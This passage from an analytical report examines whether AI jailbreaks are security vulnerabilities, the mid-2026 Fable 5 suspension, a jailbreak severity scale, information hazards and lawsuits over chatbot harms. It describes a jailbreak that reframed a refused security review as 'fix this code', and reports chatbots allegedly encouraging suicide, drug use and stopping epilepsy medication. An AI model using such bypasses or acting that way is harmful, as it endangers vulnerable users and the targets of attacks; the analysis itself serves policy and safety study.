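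A rule about physical attacks offers some support by analogy. Under that rule, taking a device apart does not normally reveal a vulnerability, but it may if the supplier has claimed that the device resists such an attack. By the same reasoning, bypassing a model's refusal may reveal a vulnerability if the developer has advertised the refusal as robust.

Under another rule, however, the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" should not count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Antivirus software is one such technique, since people expect it to miss some new viruses. A filter that looks for harmful requests seems very similar, and refusal training may be too. Such bypasses can still do harm, but the rule reserves the list for flaws that somebody can identify and repair.

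The CVE Program forbids its members to base the decision to assign a number solely on whether a product uses AI. If they cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, they should assign one so that people can at least discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. B could get a number this way, but that would be more a way to handle uncertainty than a ruling on whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability.

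Counting jailbreaks would also be difficult. Under the rules, each flaw that a supplier can fix independently gets its own number, and products that do not share the vulnerable code get separate numbers. Inception might therefore need eight numbers, although CERT/CC used one label. Even within one product, a close paraphrase might still work after one wording is blocked, and it is unclear whether that would count as a new flaw or an incomplete fix of the old one.

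OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers only to technical flaws in its own products that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, data or distributed software. It excludes problems of "behavior or content", including jailbreaks and hallucinations, and handles them through separate channels. A, B and C would therefore count as model safety issues, while D could qualify as a security vulnerability. Khlaaf's direction test produces the same division. Even so, OpenAI calls the excluded problems "AI model safety vulnerabilities", a phrase that mixes the vocabularies of safety and security.

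OpenAI's decision may not be final under the CVE rules. If a flaw is already public and the supplier has said in advance that it will not assign a CVE number, a supervising organisation must decide whether a vulnerability exists. This may make little difference for a hosted assistant, because OpenAI generally does not reserve numbers for problems on its own servers and its customers could not install a fix for them.

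Many specialists prefer to look for the flaw in the software around the model. CVE Board minutes (2025) record that a working group on AI found most issues in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. NVIDIA goes further and argues that a model's susceptibility to adversarial input is a statistical property that application designers have to allow for, not a vulnerability in the CVE sense. This approach works well for D, where the designers gave an easily manipulated model access to private mail. It is less helpful for B, because a chat assistant exists to deliver text to its user, and the application's main defences are the filters and refusals that the user has just got past.

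The list of weakness types that accompanies CVE records also separates the two cases. Analysts should consider whether a jailbreak has a different root cause from the prompt-construction flaw behind the GitLab leak, according to guidance reproduced by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre.

These decisions affect people who discover jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. They propose borrowing the norms of responsible disclosure from cybersecurity, under which a finder typically gives the supplier time to fix a flaw before publishing it. Companies could adopt that practice without agreeing that a jailbreak is a vulnerability. They would still have to settle some questions that ordinary software flaws do not raise in the same form. *Policy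 Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, asks who should assess a jailbreak that works on nearly every request, and how long the finder should stay silent when it affects every customer who uses the model through its API.

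## How severe a jailbreak is, and the Fable 5 suspension

Somebody has to decide how urgently to deal with a jailbreak, whether or not it counts as a vulnerability. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how urgent one jailbreak was, and the public lost access to a leading model for more than two weeks. Anthropic then drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks. A rating depends most on *uplift*, which is how much more a person can do with the model's help than with the tools and information they already had, although the scale looks like a security score.

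### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with refusal training, monitoring and filters called *classifiers*. Without these safeguards, ordinary users would have had access to the hacking ability of Mythos 5.

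Researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, who runs a company that helps organisations handle vulnerability reports, read their paper at Anthropic's request and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then turned its output into scripts that test the repairs, which took several manual steps. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

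The US government learned of the findings and contacted Anthropic on Friday 12 June. In Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company said that officials gave no details in the first call and asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. That evening Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

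### What each side said about the danger

Lutnick's letter warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts can be right, since Lutnick could name a danger without explaining how a particular jailbreak increases it.

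In a post summarised in the Tom's Hardware article *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, the White House adviser wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had got past the guardrails separating the consumer model from the unrestricted one. He said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the government had then acted "reluctantly". Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything.

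Anthropic also disputed the severity in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying it had seen the technique find only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It called the jailbreak narrow, unlike a *universal* jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. It argued that if governments recalled models over such findings, the leading developers could hardly release any new ones.

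Anthropic later ran a fuller comparison, in which Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit that had been demonstrated.

This is good evidence that the results in Amazon's paper gave an attacker very little uplift, although it comes from the company with the most to gain from that conclusion. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because the researchers used known and planted flaws. On harder code, the same request might have led Fable 5 to find something Haiku 4.5 would miss. Officials believed the full abilities of Mythos 5 were exposed, but they published no example. AInauten's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks* summarises a WIRED report that the National Security Agency (NSA) had also found ways round the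 safeguards, again without specifying what those methods unlocked.

Moussouris thought there had been no bypass. Defenders need a model that can find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, and she argued that Anthropic could not remove that ability without making the model worse at defence. More than a hundred security experts called for the order to be withdrawn, according to Techzine's *Fix this code*. Their call shows how much defenders valued the model, but it does not independently confirm her reading, because she appeared to be the only outside expert who had seen the paper. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, also denied that there was a jailbreak, but thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down.

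Part of the disagreement comes from how Anthropic sets its classifiers. It deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless so that harmful ones are less likely to get through, and it made this *safety margin* larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Somebody can therefore get past a safeguard and still be far from obtaining harmful output. Anthropic said this was true of the Amazon researchers, but by Sacks's account they did obtain harmful output.

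### How the suspension ended

On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, after considering "diversion risks" (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. An attacker can keep trying, although Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help. The blocking rate applies only to the technique in Amazon's paper, so it does not measure how well the classifier handles other techniques.

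The new classifier interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often, so Moussouris seems to have been right that any attempt to fix the behaviour would weaken the model for defenders. She had also written that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", which seems to have been wrong, at least for this technique.

According to AInauten's summary, the White House had wanted Fable 5 to return only if nobody could bypass its safeguards. No developer could meet that condition. Resilient Cyber describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, published the same month, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. If every model can be jailbroken, a jailbreak cannot by itself justify a recall, and the decision has to depend on how severe the jailbreak is.

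The government had no settled procedure for judging how severe a jailbreak is. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, described the severity as still contested two weeks after the order. CNAS wants the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the NSA to reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on models from across the industry. Such a test might have settled the dispute over Amazon's paper within days, because the main factual question was whether other models could do the same things.

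### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, on which it was working with its Glasswing partners. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

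| Axis | What it measures | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would be severe |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different ones |
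| Ease of weaponization | How little effort turns the technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Anthropic calls uplift "capability gain". It depends on the quality of the output as well as its content. Suppose a jailbroken model lists a hundred possible flaws, of which three are real, and an expert needs an hour to check each one. Checking the list takes him a hundred hours, which may be no faster than using an ordinary scanner. A novice could not check the flaws at all, so the list is of little use to him.

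Ease of weaponization concerns a different skill. An experienced hacker may know little about manipulating language models, and someone good at jailbreaks may not be able to tell whether an exploit works. A technique can therefore score high on one axis and low on the other.

Assessors add the four scores and read the level from the total. There is one exception, which is that a jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. With *G* for capability gain, *B* for breadth, *W* for ease of weaponization and *D* for discoverability, the rule is:

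- if *G* = 0, the level is CJS-0
- otherwise, the level depends on *G* + *B* + *W* + *D*

Assessors may raise the result but not lower it. They may raise it, for instance, if the jailbreak exploits something the developer will need a long time to fix, or if it becomes much worse when combined with another jailbreak.

Capability gain has a maximum of 4. If the other axes do too, a well-known jailbreak that works on everything at the first attempt but adds almost nothing to existing tools might score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A less familiar one that makes experts much faster might score 4 + 3 + 3 + 3, also 13. Treating them alike is defensible if each point stands for a multiple, such as ten times as many people or ten times as much help. Adding points then amounts to multiplying the quantities, similar to how safety engineers combine probability with severity. Since multiplying by zero gives zero,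 the same reasoning supports the exception for jailbreaks with no capability gain.

However, the exception makes the lowest part of the capability axis very important. If an assessor decides that the famous trick adds nothing, it rates CJS-0 despite its total of 13. The rule against lowering a level doesn't prevent this, because the assessor makes that decision before assigning a level. Whether a jailbreak adds anything was also the point in dispute in June. On Anthropic's evidence, the results in Amazon's paper would probably rate CJS-0, or very low if an assessor gave some credit for convenience. If Fox Business's account of the workaround is correct, the same three words could rate near the top of the scale.

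### Log4Shell, before and after

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free logging library that a great many Java programs use. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers take control of a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text.

Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell when no other tool or model could. The capability gain would have been large. If the technique found only this flaw, it would get no points for breadth, so the total score might understate the danger. But assessors could raise the severity level, because Anthropic lists a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely deployed software as a reason to do so.

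Suppose a jailbroken present-day model finds the same flaw. The model has done the same thing as in the earlier case, and the only difference is that attackers can now use any scanner to detect Log4Shell. The capability gain is therefore zero, and the jailbreak is CJS-0. It would still be CJS-0 if the prompt were widely available online and worked every time.

So a jailbreak can become less severe without anyone fixing it, as scanners and rival models catch up. A rating therefore needs a date, and perhaps a list of the tools the assessors compared. The baseline also affects what Anthropic tries to block. Anthropic classes vulnerability finding as low-risk if other widely available models can easily find the flaw, and as high-risk otherwise. The classifier has to apply this distinction to a request before anyone knows what the model will find, which may help explain why the company needs such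 a large safety margin.

### Comparison with CVSS and DREAD

The obvious model for the CJS scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Its base score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with the effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The Log4Shell flaw's base score has stayed at 10 since 2021 because an unpatched server is still completely exposed. The CJS scale instead rates how much a model helps someone find or exploit a flaw.

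Resilient Cyber warns that organisations have often misused CVSS by fixing flaws in order of base score. The score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or how important the affected computer is. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced deadlines based on CVSS with a decision procedure that takes more context into account, and another system estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. The CJS scale has a similar gap. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent with access to live infrastructure than in a customer-service chatbot. CNAS's rival proposal partly covers this with an axis for depth, which separates jailbreaks that work for one reply from those that last through a long agent task.

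DREAD, an older scheme from Microsoft, has categories closer to those of the CJS scale. The name stands for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Some security teams leave out discoverability or always give it the maximum, so that a flaw doesn't score lower for being obscure. Anthropic does lower the score for obscurity, giving no discoverability points to a technique known only to a trusted reporter. This is reasonable for deciding what to fix immediately, but the score could be out of date as soon as somebody leaks the prompt.

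The CJS scale is less open than DREAD to Khlaaf's charge of subjectivity, at least for capability gain. Anthropic could test whether several other models found the same flaws in the same code, and anyone with the code and access to those models could repeat the test. No similar test exists for "damage" in DREAD. Judging whether a result would "significantly" speed up an expert is harder, and would probably require trials with experts.

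Her point about design applies fully here. "Fix this code" worked because repairing a flaw requires finding it, so a developer who wants the model to repair flaws for everybody will have difficulty preventing it from finding them. Rating each successful prompt does not help with the larger decision of who should have access to a model this capable. Anthropic partly accepts this, saying it expects to block exploit development and penetration testing in Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

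Resilient Cyber thinks a severity scale will have a credibility problem if it is run by the companies whose models it rates. It would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance and is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider Anthropic's reporting programme for Fable 5 unusually open, since people can submit jailbreaks without a confidentiality agreement and also report them to other developers. But the programme covers only cybersecurity and pays nothing.

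In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own framework. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the framework grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria are close to three of Anthropic's four axes.

### Uplift as a measure of harm

CVSS and the CJS scale both use numbered levels and consider how easily an attacker can succeed, but they count different kinds of damage. CVSS counts damage to the system with the flaw. Under capability gain, Anthropic scores what a jailbreak lets the attacker do to other people's systems, not what it does to the model. By Khlaaf's direction test, the main quantity in this security score is therefore a safety quantity. The government's concern was similar, since "national security" in Lutnick's order meant protecting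 the country from what somebody might do with the model and had little to do with protecting the model itself.

Under the zero rule, a jailbreak can defeat a safeguard completely and still be rated CJS-0, so the scale gives no weight to the safeguard itself as an asset. Such a jailbreak matters only as a warning, which is presumably why Anthropic calls the level "informational" as well as "none".

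Unlike an ordinary safety rating, though, uplift counts only the danger a model adds to what an attacker could get elsewhere. Product-safety engineers rarely make that comparison. A heater that can set fire to curtains is a fire hazard even if every other heater in the shop can do the same. Similarly, under the military standard, an analyst would rate attack code that could shut down a hospital as catastrophic even if the attacker could have got it from another source.

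The comparison makes sense for a dual-use tool. If attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere, blocking it protects few people and makes work harder for defenders. But the comparison can also excuse weak safeguards across a whole industry. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. If a jailbroken Grok counts as a tool that attackers already have, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that unlocks only the same abilities gives them nothing new. The makers of Grok could say the same about Gemini. Each jailbreak would then rate CJS-0, although the public would be safer if all the companies repaired their safeguards together.

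FAR.AI avoids this problem by measuring how much a reliable jailbreak costs the attacker. The result doesn't depend on what rival models can do, and it is much closer to a traditional measure of security. But it doesn't show whether the help that the jailbreak unlocks is worth having. A developer deciding what to do about the attack code (output B) could use both figures, but would also need to know roughly how many people would try and what they would attack. Those estimates are part of a full argument about risk.

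Neither figure is much use for assessing the self-harm content (output C). The CJS scale covers only cybersecurity, but extending it would not help, because capability gain is the wrong thing to measure here. The user may be able to find similar text elsewhere in a few minutes, so the capability gain could be close to zero. Receiving the text from an assistant he has been confiding in may still do him serious harm.

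## When the harm is carried by information

The wrong drug dose (output A), the attack code (output B) and the self-harm content (output C) lead to injury in different ways. Safety engineers have long dealt with misleading information but have much less experience with information that is accurate and still dangerous. Courts distinguished such cases long before chat assistants existed.

### Whether text can be a hazard

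Most hazards that product engineers deal with act directly on the body. A live wire, for example, injures people whatever they believe about it. Text causes injury only when someone reads it and responds. One could therefore argue that the real hazard in A is the medicine and the model only influences how the user handles it.

In other fields, engineers treat misleading signals as safety problems. Railway engineers consider showing green when there is a train ahead one of the worst faults a signal can have, even though the signal never touches anyone. Guide 51's definition of a hazard does not require physical contact either, and Khlaaf includes mental injury in her severity categories.

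Correcting a single false dose would not remove the hazard in A, because the model would still tend to state other false doses. But an answer can also become a hazard itself if the user posts it on a forum, where it may mislead people who have never used the model.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) applies the word "hazard" directly to model outputs. The benchmark, made for the industry consortium MLCommons, covers eleven hazard categories, including indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, and defamation. Each answer is scored for *enablement* and *legitimization*, or roughly, whether it helps someone do harm and whether it presents the harm as acceptable. An answer may do only one of these, such as dry instructions that only enable harm or a sympathetic reply that only legitimizes it.

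Across eight models with public weights, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 per cent to 18.65 per cent when the team rewrote the requests using known jailbreak techniques. The increases were largest for violent crime and indiscriminate weapons, where a user is most likely to resemble the one in B. The benchmark tests only single prompts, so it cannot reproduce the long conversation in C.

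### Four routes from text to injury

| Route | Is the content true? | What does the reader want? | What completes the harm? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False information that someone relies on | No | A correct answer | He acts on the error | A |
| True information that someone wants for a harmful end | Yes | The means to hurt others | He decides to use it | B |
| Content that affects the reader's own mind or conduct | Often neither true nor false | Company, comfort, or a way to hurt himself | His feelings or behaviour change | C |
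| Content that is itself the wrong | False in defamation, true in a breach of privacy | It varies | Somebody receives it | D |

The leaked mail (output D) partly resembles B, because the attacker wants true information and may use it later. But the user loses his privacy as soon as the attacker has the mail, whatever the attacker does next, so D fits the last row better.

Defamation is the older example of content that is wrongful in itself. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters was a defendant in a lawsuit. OpenAI replied that its warnings about unreliable output were "repeated, prominent, clear, and specific" (Johnson, 2025, *ChatGPT Output Can't Be Defamation, OpenAI Tells Ga. Court*). The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because a reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. So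 even in a defamation case, the result depended partly on whether a reader would believe the text. Reputational damage also falls outside Guide 51's definition of harm.

One conversation can cause harm in several ways. Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026) describes a lawsuit over a 19-year-old student's death from an accidental overdose. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged and normalised his drug use, gave him detailed advice, and failed to warn him about lethal combinations. A better-informed model might have given him that warning, but it would not necessarily have stopped encouraging his drug use.

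### Misleading information in aviation and medicine

Aviation engineers call the kind of failure in A *hazardously misleading information*, and they set numerical limits on it. In satellite navigation, for example, a receiver that guides an aircraft towards a runway always has some error, and a small error does no harm. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation standards, therefore sets an *alert limit*, the largest error that an approach can tolerate. For a Category I approach, in which the pilot must be able to see the runway by about 60 metres above it, the limit is 40 metres horizontally and between 10 and 35 metres vertically.

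The receiver has no exact position to check its estimate against, so it cannot measure its true error. It calculates a *protection level*, a distance that its error should almost never exceed. If the vertical alert limit is 35 metres, for example, the approach can continue with a protection level of 25 metres. If the protection level rises to 45 metres, the receiver warns the pilot, who abandons the approach, even though the true error may be only two metres. The dangerous case is a true error of 50 metres while the protection level is still 25 metres. If no warning arrives within six seconds, the information is hazardously misleading, which ICAO allows at most twice in ten million approaches.

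The limit applies to errors without a warning, so a system can meet it by giving no answer when it is unsure. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on cockpit displays follows the same principle. A false attitude (the angle of the aircraft to the horizon) on both pilots' main displays could be catastrophic, so designers must keep its probability to about one in a billion per flight hour. The guidance allows both displays to go blank far more often, because the pilots can then turn to a standby instrument.

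An assistant that misstated one dose in 2,000, as in the earlier example, would be wrong 2,500 times as often as ICAO allows. The comparison is a little unfair because many wrong doses do no harm. A developer could still copy the method by setting a maximum tolerable error for a dose, estimating the possible error in each answer, and withholding the answer if the estimate exceeds the maximum. Estimating the error would be difficult, however. Navigation engineers base protection levels on well-studied errors in satellite clocks, orbits and signals, but nobody has a comparable account of why a language model gets a particular dose wrong. If a medicine has an official leaflet, checking the dose against it avoids the problem.

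Regulators of medical software start from how much a decision depends on the information. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum published a framework in 2014 that combines this with the patient's condition, in four categories from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest):

| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
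|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

The same false number can therefore matter more or less depending on who reads it. A US statute uses a related idea to exempt some software from regulation as a medical device. The exemption covers certain recommendations to health professionals who can independently review the basis for a recommendation and do not have to rely primarily on the software. It would not cover recommendations to the user in A, who is not a health professional. But the framework and the statute both concern software with a medical purpose, and a developer can say that its general assistant has none.

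Two suits filed in 2026 challenge that position. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a Florida pastor's claim that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. In October the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, accused ChatGPT of effectively practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They say that before she died, she followed a schedule ChatGPT had designed and reduced her daily medication from 400 milligrams to zero. No court has tested that claim, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026).

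Wan's case differs from a misprint because a schedule for stopping a drug can have consistent figures and still be dangerous for someone who should not stop. An automatic check of individual doses might pass each step, so the assistant would also have to recognise that it should not help with the plan.

### Accurate information for a willing reader

None of these methods helps with B, because the code is correct. A warning on the output would be useless too, since the user already knows the code is dangerous and wants it for that reason.

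In both A and B, a human act comes between the text and the injury. The user in A swallows the tablets as the answer recommends, and he would stop if he knew the truth. The user in B knows the truth and separately decides to attack someone. He also does not have to trust the model as a patient does, because he can run the code on his own machine and ask for a correction if it fails.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave such dangers a vocabulary in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The restriction to true information excludes A. Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by the form in which the information travels:

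- a *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen
- an *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details
- an *attention hazard* comes from pointing out something already known, so that more people notice its importance
- an *evocation hazard* comes from a way of presenting something that sets off harmful mental states

He also sorts them by effect. An *enemy hazard*, for example, strengthens an adversary.

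B is a data hazard because the user gets working code. If the model had only told him which kind of hospital equipment tends to go unpatched, that might be an idea hazard, or an attention hazard if security researchers had already published it. Measuring uplift only by whether the information is on the internet can miss attention hazards. A model that picks the one useful report out of ten thousand public ones reveals nothing new but may save an attacker weeks. To count that saving as uplift, an assessor has to measure the attacker's time as well as the content.

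Bostrom's list includes trivial hazards, such as spoiling the end of a film, and gives no way to rate how severe each hazard is. Identifying information as hazardous also does not settle whether to suppress it, because it may do more good than harm. For example, defenders need attack code to test their repairs, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed.

### A trial with 153 novices

How much harm true information does also depends on whether the reader can use it. Concern about biological weapons often rests on models' high scores in written biology tests. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether a model would help beginners do laboratory work by hand. Their study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), included 153 people with little or no laboratory experience.

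The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone in a real laboratory, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to produce a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to choose the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

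The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with models did so (5.2 per cent), and five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance easily explains. The group with models did better at growing cells (68.8 per cent succeeded, against 55.3), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, access to models made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

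Some of the difficulty came from the models, which often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, errors the novices could not recognise. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows how to handle cells, which is hard to explain in writing.

The trial cannot rule out that the models helped. The researchers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group to finish. With so few successes in either group, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which might stop an attacker or might be where a model helps most. They warn against using the result to estimate the worst case at the frontier. Most of the models dated from the first half of 2025, and companies had released several stronger generations by the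 end of 2026.

The result also transfers poorly to B. In biology, the reader has to turn the text into careful manual work, and most of the novices failed at that. Attack code needs no such step, because a computer can run it as written. If the model is an agent with network access, the user may not have to run the code at all. The trial therefore gives developers some reassurance about novices in laboratories in 2025, but very little about novices with computers.

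### Charts, mushrooms and a manual for contract killers

In the United States, the maker of a defective product can be *strictly liable* for the injuries it causes, meaning the victim does not have to prove carelessness. Courts have had to decide whether published information counts as a product under this rule.

In *Aetna Casualty v. Jeppesen* (1981), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a chart for landing at Las Vegas, where an airliner had crashed in 1964. The chart's figures were correct, but it showed a view covering 15 miles from the airport next to one covering three miles, as if both were drawn to the same scale. The court accepted that this made the chart defective. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the same court upheld the same publisher's liability for a chart that accurately reproduced a faulty government landing procedure. By that reasoning, a developer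 whose model gave a wrong drug dose could not excuse the error by showing that the model had learned it from someone else's web page.

*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) reached the opposite result. Two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had judged safe using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. The Ninth Circuit refused to treat the book's contents as a product. It compared an aeronautical chart to a compass, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use one. The court feared that strict liability for ideas would discourage authors, and held that the publisher had no duty to check the facts. It also suggested that software which fails to produce the result it was designed for might count as a product.

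The distinction is not very convincing from the victims' side, since the mushroom pickers relied on the book as completely as the pilots relied on the chart. It makes more sense as a way of protecting authors. An assistant resembles both, because it can calculate a dose for one patient's age and weight, like an instrument, and explain the reasons in prose, like a book.

All three cases were about misleading information. The nearest precedent for B is probably *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a murderer followed a published manual for contract killers. Another federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, let the victims' relatives sue the publisher for aiding and abetting the crime. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help criminals. A developer that trains its model to refuse such requests would not concede this, so the case is of limited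 use to B's victims.

### The chatbot suits

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first prominent case about harm like that in C. A Florida mother sued the company behind Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In a motion reproduced in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company argued that the First Amendment bars liability for harmful speech, and compared the case to dismissed suits over music, films, television and video games.

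In May 2025 the judge declined to classify the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage, as Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains. She let the product liability claims continue only where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions within it. The case settled before the court reached the merits, so Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes whether a chatbot is a product as an open question.

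The judge's distinction works well for a missing age check, which is clearly part of the app. It is harder to apply to a character's warmth. The developer chooses that warmth in training, as a carmaker chooses the feel of a steering wheel, but users experience it only through the character's words.

*Raine v. OpenAI* raises the same difficulty. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, say that ChatGPT coached him towards suicide. When he worried that his parents would blame themselves, it allegedly told him that he did not owe them his survival, a reply quoted in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). That reply contains no factual error. The complaint also alleges that he used a method the chatbot had described, and that description may well have been accurate. The family's accusations against the company therefore concern both the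 chatbot's influence on him and the information it gave him.

OpenAI responded in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused the teenager's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he had misused ChatGPT, citing terms of use that require parental consent for anyone under 18 and forbid users to bypass its safeguards.

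California's standard jury instructions accept misuse as a defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and it therefore counts as the sole cause of the harm. Safety standards use a similar concept, reasonably foreseeable misuse. This test puts OpenAI in a difficult position, because the chatbot's more than 100 referrals to sources of help suggest both that a safeguard was working and that the company expected suicidal people to use its product. Banning a behaviour in the terms of use does not make it unforeseeable. Causation is probably the stronger defence, because the user's earlier suicidal thoughts make it hard to establish what would have happened without the chatbot.

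In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases, including *Raine*, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December there were 33. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the central question is still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, which would protect the company from strict liability. The families say ChatGPT is defective because it is designed to put emotional intimacy before safety.

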